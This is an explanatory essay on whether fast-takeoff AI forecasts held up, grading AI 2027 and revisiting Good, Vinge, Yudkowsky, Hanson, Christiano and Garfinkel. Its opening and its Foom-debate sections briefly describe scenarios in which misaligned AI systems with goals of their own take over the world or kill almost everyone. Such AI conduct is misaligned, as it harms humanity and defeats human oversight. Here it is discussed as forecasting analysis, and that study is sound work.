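# Were Fast-Takeoff Forecasts Vindicated If AI Progress Was Slower Than They Predicted?

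## What did fast-takeoff forecasts claim, and what would vindicate them?

A fast-takeoff forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will at some point speed up its own development so much that it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within about a year. Many such forecasts also give an early date. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and early in 2027 they nearly take over all coding at a fictional American company. About a year later, they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030.

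*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's February review of its own scenario, put progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. One sympathetic reader, who had assessed the scenario a few months earlier, called the grade fair and replied that the scenario's record had looked "pretty damn good, if a bit slower than advertised". Critics had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the slower pace. When Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to a later date, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the world had been building itself "around a fantasy".

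People disagreed in this way even about a single test result. *AI 2027* forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A supportive post from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, called a late-September score of 82% "remarkably close". The AI Futures Project took 74.5% as the best score for the period and found progress on the test surprisingly slow. Part of that disagreement is about which cutoff date to use. Much of the rest, here and in the wider argument, arises because people mean different things by "the forecast" and "vindicated".

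### Takeoff and timeline

Takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human experts to AI that far surpasses them, and takeoff speed is how long that transition takes, regardless of when it starts. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given milestone. A forecaster can expect human-level AI next year followed by a thirty-year takeoff, or human-level AI in 2060 followed by a three-month takeoff.

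Cotra (2026) writes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that the first of those combinations is now common. A decade ago, people debating the dangers of AI disagreed mostly about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would arrive. Today even relative sceptics often expect it within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them stay calm because they expect it to change the physical world only slowly. She adds that people with the shortest timelines tend to mean a less capable system by "AGI", and measuring from that easier milestone makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is.

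The AI Futures Project's figures also depend on the choice of start and end points. Its members usually start counting when AI can take over coding at a leading company, which comes before AI matches experts in everything else, and they stop at superintelligence. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said their test for superintelligence is that the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median human.

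The meaning of "fast" has also changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic categories of fast, moderate and slow takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. On that scale, the year-long takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate, and so is the takeoff Cotra calls "slow", in which the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science. Most current writers call a takeoff of about a year or less fast, so an old forecast of a fast takeoff and a new one can differ by a factor of a hundred or more in the duration they predict.

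### The feedback loop

The usual reason for expecting the passage to be short goes back to a 1964 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which jefftk (2026) revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The modern version starts earlier, with AI that is merely good at AI research. Better AI does faster research, which produces better AI, and the cycle repeats.

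Bostrom put the idea into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If a human team of fixed size supplies all the effort and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence rises in a straight line. If the system itself supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. But if difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again. If effort grows enough faster than difficulty, each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, all the later doublings would in theory fit within two years of the start, until some physical limit intervened.

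A loop therefore does not guarantee an explosion. Forecasters disagree about how the numerator and denominator move, and how much of the world the loop has to include. In the fast view Cotra describes, fully automating AI research is enough for software alone to carry AI to vastly superhuman ability within months. In the slow view, growth feeds on itself only once machines have also taken over the physical work behind AI, so it builds more gradually and has visible effects in industry first. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think automation might speed up research modestly, or merely keep science moving at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

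### Median and mode

Forecasters who are honest about their uncertainty spread probability over many dates. They can summarize that spread by its mode, the single most likely date, or by its median, the date with even odds on either side. For AI milestones the two usually differ, because a milestone can arrive only a little earlier than expected but could arrive decades later. For example, suppose a forecaster assigns a 20% chance to 2027, 17% to 2028 and 13% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over the years after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

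In the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, that other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

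Few readers noticed the distinction between mode and median. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". He had, but the size of the change depends on which figures are compared. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and several other outlets had compared its old mode with newer figures of a different kind. The delay looks like almost four years if the old mode, 2027, is compared with Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for AGI, December 2030. Between his old and new medians, it was about two and a half years. The complaint is fair, but readers were always likely to notice the year in the title *AI 2027* and miss a footnote, and the group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or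 its new mode very prominently.

Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of takeoff speed. Lifland told AXRP that his median date was 2032 for AI that can take over coding and 2035 for AI better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task. His median for the interval between them was about 1.25 years, even though the two dates are three years apart. Long tails cause the discrepancy. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 2, 5 or 10 years, and the second is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 9 years later, independently of the first. The median wait is 5 years for the first milestone and, across the nine possible combinations, 11 years for the second. The medians are therefore six years apart, even though the median interval is two years.

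### Five claims in one forecast

A forecast such as *AI 2027* makes several claims that people tend to accept or reject together. The claim about direction is that capabilities will rise a great deal, enough for Kokotajlo and colleagues to expect an impact over the next decade greater than that of the Industrial Revolution. The claim about rate is how fast capabilities will rise, and the claim about date is when they will reach a particular milestone. The claim about shape is that growth will accelerate, in this case from two years of gradual improvement to an explosion lasting about one year. The claim about mechanism is that the feedback loop will cause this acceleration.

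Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a forecaster writing in January 2030 about an index of AI ability that stands at 100 might make the five predictions in the middle column below. The right-hand column describes a world for each prediction in which it comes true and the other four fail. In every row except the one for date, human programmers keep their jobs past 2032.

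| Claim | What she predicts | A world in which only this comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The index will end up several times higher. | It creeps up 5 points a year for a century because companies keep buying more computers. |
| Rate | It will gain 40 points in the first year. | It gains 40 points from one huge purchase of computers, then stays at 140 for good. |
| Date | In 2032 a leading AI company will let its last human programmer go. | The index hardly moves. In 2032 the company stops writing software and lives off what it has. |
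| Shape | Each year's gain will be double the last. | It gains 1, 2, 4 and 8 points as research budgets double, then hits a ceiling at 115. |
| Mechanism | AI will do the research that improves AI. | AI does the research, but the problems harden faster than it improves. The gains shrink from 3 points to 2, to 1, to nothing. |

Real cases are less clear-cut, but the date, speed and mechanism of a predicted takeoff can still be judged separately. Kokotajlo pushed his dates back during 2025, but in February 2026 he still expected a takeoff of about a year. AI could also speed up AI research without a takeoff following. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts evidence that this speedup is happening at one leading company, but denies that it shows superintelligence is near. He points out that people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from AI that is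 superhuman at AI research to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Progress on that step might depend on data from fields outside AI research.

### Three meanings of "vindicated"

In the most literal sense, a forecast is vindicated if its stated prediction came true. Testing this requires the original wording and a record of what happened. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, uses roughly this method. It closes each edition with about ten falsifiable predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. By this standard, a prediction is a miss if the event happens in the thirteenth month, even if the forecaster clearly foresaw it.

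A scenario is hard to judge by this standard because every added detail makes the whole less likely to come true. Lifland told AXRP that the team had knowingly filled in particulars it thought improbable. For instance, the team gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI systems develop in the story. Nobody should expect the full story to happen as written, and its failure to do so would tell us little. It is fairer to judge the main claims, but only as they were stated. Someone who gives even odds of AGI by 2028 has not said that it will arrive by then, and a single outcome cannot show those odds to be wrong. Grading probabilities takes a scoring rule and, preferably, many questions. The central date also has yet to pass, so at the end of 2026 we can check the predicted progress leading up to 2027 but not the takeoff itself.

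"Vindicated" can also mean that a forecast came closer than its rivals, even if it missed every number. Judging this requires comparing it with other people's predictions of the same quantities, made at about the same time and covering the same period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with unusually strong records at predicting world events, underestimated the pace by the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Such comparisons mainly test predictions of direction and rate. Someone who predicts eighteen months of ordinary progress better than anyone else may still be wrong about a later acceleration.

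Finally, by "vindicated" people sometimes mean that a forecast's reasoning was sound. The outcome alone doesn't show this, because a forecast can be right by luck despite a bad argument, or wrong despite a good one because of an event nobody could have foreseen. Judging the reasoning means asking whether the assumptions were defensible given what the forecasters knew at the time, whether the calculations were correct, and whether the proposed mechanism turned out to operate. *AI 2027* has a mixed record on its calculations. Outside critics found faults in the model behind its dates, and Lifland accepted some of them and adjusted the model. Evidence for the mechanism would be a measured speed-up in AI research caused by AI itself, which can appear well before any takeoff.

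The same evidence can help a forecast in one of these senses and hurt it in another. The research group METR estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. In November 2026, after this estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027 as the likely year for AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research. That made the scenario's date look better than it had for a year. But less than three months earlier, the same group of forecasters had published results from their newer model, and even the most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

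## How did the fast-takeoff predictions made before 2022 turn out?

Older forecasts are easier to check than *AI 2027*, because most of their dates have passed. Nearly all of the dates were too early. Nobody can check the predicted takeoff speeds yet, because no takeoff has happened. Some of the predicted mechanisms fit the AI of 2026 surprisingly well, but others assumed a way of building AI that the leading companies don't use.

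### Good and Vinge

Good (1965) introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine far beyond any human intellect within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this is a mild miss because "more probable than not" can mean as little as 51%.

Good gave no figure for the speed of the intelligence explosion. The closest he came was to say that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Nobody has been able to test this estimate, but if it is right, it is a reason to expect a short takeoff, because the gap between the two machines is small.

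He was much more accurate about what the machine would be like. He expected a very large, highly parallel artificial neural network that would learn partly from reward and punishment and handle ordinary language very easily. Today's large language models come close to that description. Good also expected a period in which people and machines working closely together would produce the best intellectual work. His suggestion that artificial neurons might connect by miniature radio transmitters was less accurate.

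The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more careful about dates. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened "before 2005 or after 2030". When friends asked in 2010 whether events were on schedule, he kept that range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). A twenty-five-year range is easier to hit than a single date, but the forecast could still prove right, and few other dated forecasts of its age still could.

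Vinge expected a runaway faster than any earlier technical revolution. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began, and the only analogy he could offer was the rise of humankind. His forecast relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought software would take many false starts, so superhuman AI would probably not arrive until machines were considerably more powerful than a brain. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

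Vinge also described in advance a possible sign that his forecast was failing. If the sceptics were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Individual processors did stop getting faster at the old rate in that decade, but manufacturers moved to chips that do many calculations at once, and AI developers later used such chips to train neural networks. Vinge was right to watch hardware, though his predicted date may still prove wrong.

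### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did as much as anyone to make the dangers of AI widely known, began writing about its arrival as a teenager. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and called 2005 preferable. He meant 2010 as a deadline and wrote that it was "not the most likely date", though people sometimes quote both years as forecasts. He set it because he believed that nanotechnology (the building of materials and machines atom by atom) would probably destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first.

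The deadline did depend on a forecast, though, and that forecast failed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". It also quotes a 2001 forecast by Yudkowsky's small institute that its own AI system would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The original text called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. All of those dates have passed, including 2020, which Yudkowsky had named in 1999 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to far surpass human ability.

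Yudkowsky's mechanism was the "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. His 1999 plan called for a whole industry to build it, because he thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He proposed that AI should first earn money as a tool for programmers, since it was naturally suited to working with source code, and that the profits would attract the people and computing power to improve it. After founding the institute in 2000, he added a note that a private research team might manage with fewer resources.

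The version Yudkowsky dropped was closer to what happened. Coding tools became one of the AI industry's main products, and demand for them helped pay for better models. But he expected the intelligence to come from brilliant hand-written design. He rejected the idea that it would take just "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", which is roughly how companies now train large language models.

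### The 2008 debate

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether an AI could improve itself explosively, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in June 2011.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart deliberately used computer tools to build better computer tools, years ahead of nearly everyone else. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools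 need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between competitors, so rivals can copy what works.

Yudkowsky's main example was the human species. Chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture as ours, yet no chimpanzee can do science. He concluded that a modest change in design had carried one species over a threshold, after which no other animal could compete. He pointed out that getting 90% of a phone number right does not get you 90% of the person you are calling. An AI project might cross a similar threshold and then keep improving its system, while its rivals would still rely on human brains, which nobody can rewire.

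At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky called the scenario he usually pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". (Garfinkel quotes the phrase as part of the 2008 debate.) In this scenario, a small team combines published research with some deep insights of its own and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel reports that when Hanson pressed him in the 2008 exchange on how big the resulting jump might be, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred billion billion) in little more than a week.

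The two men's expectations differed on four points that bear on the years before a takeoff.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| How much does hardware matter? | Little. A small team with the right ideas needs only modest computing power. | A good deal. Computing will probably still be expensive when the other technologies are ready. |
| Where does ability come from? | A few deep insights into how minds work. | Accumulated content and many small improvements. |
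| Will one project pull far ahead? | Yes, once it crosses the threshold. | Probably not, because innovations spread. |
| Will the economy change first? | Not much, until the AI can improve itself. | Yes, as many firms build and use better machines. |

Hanson was clearly closer to the truth than Yudkowsky on hardware. Companies train their best models in huge data centres full of specialised chips, and more computing power has been one of the main sources of progress. Building AI has turned out to be partly a matter of "throw warm computers at the problem", a description Yudkowsky rejected in 2011.

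It is harder to say whether insight or content has mattered more. Garfinkel sides with Hanson, since modern AI depends on enormous quantities of data. But a few general learning methods extracted the knowledge from raw text, without people assembling it piece by piece. That is some support for Yudkowsky's view that a good general design can account for most of an AI's abilities. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and games against itself, and within three days it surpassed the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw that AI would advance through deep learning. Hanson thought the most likely way to get human abilities into a computer was to scan a brain and run a model of it, and nobody is close to doing that with a human brain.

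No project has pulled far ahead so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best freely downloadable ones trail by months. Ideas spread roughly as Hanson described in 2011, when he said that Silicon Valley software companies accept that their secrets will leak as employees come and go. Yudkowsky's institute, by contrast, planned to keep its own best insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish. But Yudkowsky expected a project to break away after AI passed a threshold, so a close race before that point doesn't rule out a breakaway later. The record does undermine his picture of the front-runner as a small team that hardly anyone has noticed.

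By 2026 AI companies were taking in tens of billions of dollars a year from customers, with no takeoff yet, which also undermines Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would barely affect the economy until the end. Hanson does better here, although he was no gradualist in the ordinary sense. He thought that cheap copies of human minds would quickly transform the labour market. He even granted Yudkowsky one way that a sudden takeover could happen, though he considered it unlikely. If computing was already cheap when someone first got a brain model to work, that person could run many fast copies at once.

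### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made Hanson's side of the argument more precise. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful, because many developers are trying and a slightly worse version is usually possible a little earlier and already worth having. This weaker AI could raise world economic growth to something like 50% a year, though it might not double the economy in a year. Christiano thought the gap would probably last years, rather than months or decades.

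He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should appear before AI that is brilliant at it, and will already have sped up progress by the time the brilliant kind arrives. As for chimpanzees, evolution had not been selecting them for the ability to do science or invent technology, so a small change in what it selected for could have produced a large gain in those abilities. AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to miss such a large and easy gain.

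Christiano also proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes this test in a study that looked for times in history when output doubled quickly without a slower doubling first. The likely cases it found are in the distant past, including the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, and even the Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this test.

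Many people misunderstood the word "slow". World output now grows by about 3% a year after inflation, and at that rate it takes more than twenty-three years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, which the world as a whole has never come near. If the economy doubled in eight years, then in four, two and one, it would be sixteen times its original size after fifteen years, whereas growth of 3% would have added 56%. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, which has a gradual, continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down. In the model it describes, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

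### The 2021 exchange

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed out objections to Christiano's essay as he read it, and the two then argued in a chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They began with a dispute about wording. Christiano had presented slow takeoff as the view that AI would have large effects sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. He said that people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected those effects to come later when measured from 2021, even if they came earlier relative to superintelligence.

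Their more important disagreement was about growth. Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. Yudkowsky rejected that description. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until, within seconds, everyone died and AI began converting the world into something worthless. On that view, output would never double within a year, because the economy would end before growth sped up.

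Christiano, who put the odds of a slow takeoff at about 70%, expected a conspicuous boom in the last few years before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky expected business more or less as usual. Growth of 3% in 2026 is compatible with both forecasts if superintelligence is still a good way off, but it counts against Christiano's if superintelligence is near. If AI made world output double during 2029, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled over a four-year period ending by December 2028. With growth of about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, output would then have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If the first one-year doubling came in 2031 instead, growth of 19% a year from the start of 2027 would be enough.

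But the test measures output, and an AI's abilities could grow much faster than the economy. Suppose AI passed from human level to superintelligence within six months in 2028, and shortages of power stations, factories and permits then held growth to 20% a year for four years. The takeoff in ability would be fast, but it would count as slow under Christiano's test. AI could also put people in serious danger well before its effects appeared in output figures. The two men eventually found a question that could be settled sooner, which was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the answer would be little evidence about takeoff itself.

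### The end point and the path

Yudkowsky has often defended his older arguments by saying that they were about where AI would end up, not how it would get there. We can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, he might have been right that self-improving AI would leave humans far behind, even though he pictured the wrong kind of project building it. His wording in 2011 gives this defense some support, because he introduced the basement as a scenario that he and his colleagues "tend to visualize", which is weaker than a forecast.

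Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky about the end point. At their 2011 debate, an audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, would be enough to take over the world. Hanson had "no doubt" that it would, and thought an object the size of a phone would probably be enough too. Their debate was about the path, specifically whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued that they would, and defended the details when Hanson challenged them. He said he expected the first true AI to be a one-of-a-kind prototype from a research project, and a single project to cross the threshold.

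We can therefore still check his claims about computing power, the size of the team and the economy before takeoff, and so far they look wrong. His claims about what happens after the threshold can't be tested until AI can improve itself without human help. If the defence is that Yudkowsky predicted only the end point, then progress towards it along a path he did not expect earns him little credit until AI gets there.

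### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, wrote his criticism after Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He wanted to persuade people not to give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who had long thought about the subject. Besides the failed dates and the debate with Hanson, he listed two cases in which he believed Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never properly acknowledged his mixed record. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

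The choice of examples drew the angriest replies. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he had long since told readers of his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. His defenders compared citing it to digging up somebody's school essays. They added that he and many others in the field still held the views he had defended against Hanson, so it made no sense to demand that he admit they were mistakes.

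Garfinkel answered that old forecasts are the useful ones, because enough time has passed to see how they turned out. He also rejected the comparison with school essays, because few twenty-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. This seems right to me as a way to score forecasts, if not to judge the forecaster's character. A forecast still counts as a miss after the forecaster disowns it, though disowning it shows that the forecaster has learned something.

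The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection, which was that Yudkowsky had worked out important ideas before almost anyone else, and that for people who do that, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Cautious experts have cleaner records partly because they make fewer large claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still take the general direction of his views seriously, since such thinkers are mainly useful for showing which ideas deserve attention.

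Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. The probability assigned to extinction from AI can greatly change the value of other work. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases makes a difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the risk from AI is below 50%.

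Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He also narrowed his claim about takeoff, saying that it had been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff because its advocates had not yet dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slow one. When other writers later published such arguments, a number of people in the field moved towards expecting a slower takeoff.

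## How much slower than predicted was progress in 2025 and early 2026?

The AI Futures Project's 65% grade for *AI 2027* covered events through the end of 2025. In August 2026 the group raised the figure to about 75%. Both figures average very uneven results. For example, OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, while AI's acceleration of AI research scored only 17%. The size of the shortfall therefore depends a good deal on how the results are weighted.

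### The scenario and its authors' medians

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 the first AI agents can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet, but they often bungle these tasks. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the biggest data centres in the world and has a model called Agent-1, which takes about 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4.

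Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that in the AI 2027 scenario, software progress with AI is 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 as it would be with humans alone. The factor reaches 1.9 by the end of that year, and a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper.

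Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to 2028 by then. According to the AI Futures Project's record of its members' past forecasts, this was mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him that a gap would remain between high benchmark scores and real engineering work. Lifland's medians at publication were 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. The two versions of the team's model gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland added time because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete.

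These medians change what a grade of 65% means. In the scenario, the superhuman coder appears 23 months after publication. Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, had a median of mid-2030, 63 months after publication, which implied an average of a little over a third of the scenario's pace. If the early pace is any guide to the later one, progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland expected.

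### How the pace multiplier works

The group's method has four steps. Write a detailed story with dates and numbers. Wait. Check whether events are roughly following the story and, if they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it. Then move the forecast for later events earlier or later to match. The estimate of relative speed is the pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is exactly on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a level that reality has already reached, it comes to

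pace multiplier = time the scenario took to reach the level / time reality took to reach it

Company valuation is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached it in October. If "June" means the middle of the month, the scenario took about two and a half months and OpenAI took about six, so the multiplier is 2.5 / 6, or 0.42. The group's own figure was 0.44. Reading "June" as the first of the month would give 0.32, and the thirtieth would give 0.48.

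If a quantity hasn't yet reached the level the scenario predicted, a grader can find the date when the scenario passed the quantity's present level. Suppose that at the end of December 2025 a quantity stood where the scenario had put it at the end of August. Five months of predicted progress would then have taken nine months, a multiplier of 0.56.

A multiplier for a single quantity over nine months is very noisy. Companies set their valuations when they raise money, so the figure stays flat for months and then jumps. In spring 2026 Lifland wrote in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend, close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026. The grade had risen from 44% to near 100% within a few months. It still depended on the source, because the trillion-dollar figures came from private trading in existing shares, while OpenAI's official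 valuation was $852 billion.

### The February 2026 grade

The AI Futures Project used the end of 2025 as its cutoff. The main results were as follows.

| Measure | Predicted | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 | 0.44 |
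| Coding time horizon | Two different curves | Rapid growth | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| AI research uplift | Rising from an estimated level in early 2025 | Rose from a lower level | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

When the group combined results by category, it got an overall pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the method. When it averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The difference comes largely from computing power, which accounts for 7 of the 15 predictions. As an invented example, if all seven compute predictions scored 95% and the other eight scored 55%, the mean over the fifteen predictions would be 74%. If compute were instead one of five equally weighted categories, the mean would be 63%.

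The group preferred the lower figure, 65%, because it didn't want nearly half the grade to depend on chips and data centres. Its members are mostly unsure how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI, and they can track capability directly. Their reason is sensible, and the choice made their own forecast look worse. But a reader who hears only "65%" won't know that an equally simple average of the same predictions gives 84%.

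The clearest shortfall was in test scores. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the scenario came out. The forecast was for a gain of 13 percentage points in a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5. Respondents to a survey of predictions for 2025 also guessed too high, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the best model reached 81%. But these misses don't show that scores rose slowly on benchmarks in general. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the survey's median respondent was almost exactly right about a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

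The same respondents underestimated revenue by a factor of about two. Cotra, who took the survey in December 2024, reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast revenue unusually well. Lifland has said that revenue and valuation together progressed at 80% of the predicted pace. If that is a simple average with valuation's 44%, revenue alone was at about 116%.

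Computing power grew roughly as predicted, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before the scenario was published. The group was very uncertain about this because companies now disclose little about how they train their models.

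### Two grades for the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR measures time horizons for coding tasks. The AI Futures Project found that time horizons at the 80% success rate had grown at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one comparison and 0.66 times by another. The two comparisons used the same measurements but different predictions.

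In April 2025 the team shared a graph with a curve meant to show roughly how time horizons grow in the scenario. Lifland later explained that the curve came from a simplified version of their model, in which each doubling took 15% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity in a finite time, which would be 30 months if the first doubling took four and a half. The team had tuned the curve so that a superhuman coder would arrive at about the right date. They had left out the effect of AI on AI research and crudely compensated by making the doublings shorten faster.

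The graph contained an error, and its curve rose faster during 2025 than the full model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Actual progress was about as fast as the model's path predicted (1.04 times the pace) but much slower than the published curve (0.66 times). Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted corrections from outside critics, including titotal, to whom they paid a $500 bounty, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

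Either grade is fair to use, for different purposes. The grade for the public prediction is 0.66, because the curve on the graph is what people saw. The 1.04 is more relevant to whether the team's reasoning was sound, but it deserves some suspicion because the team selected that path for comparison from the many its model simulated. The team says its newer model would have produced a grade between the two. To match the scenario's speed, the 80% time horizon would have to reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 under the old model and about a year under the new one, roughly seventeen times as long.

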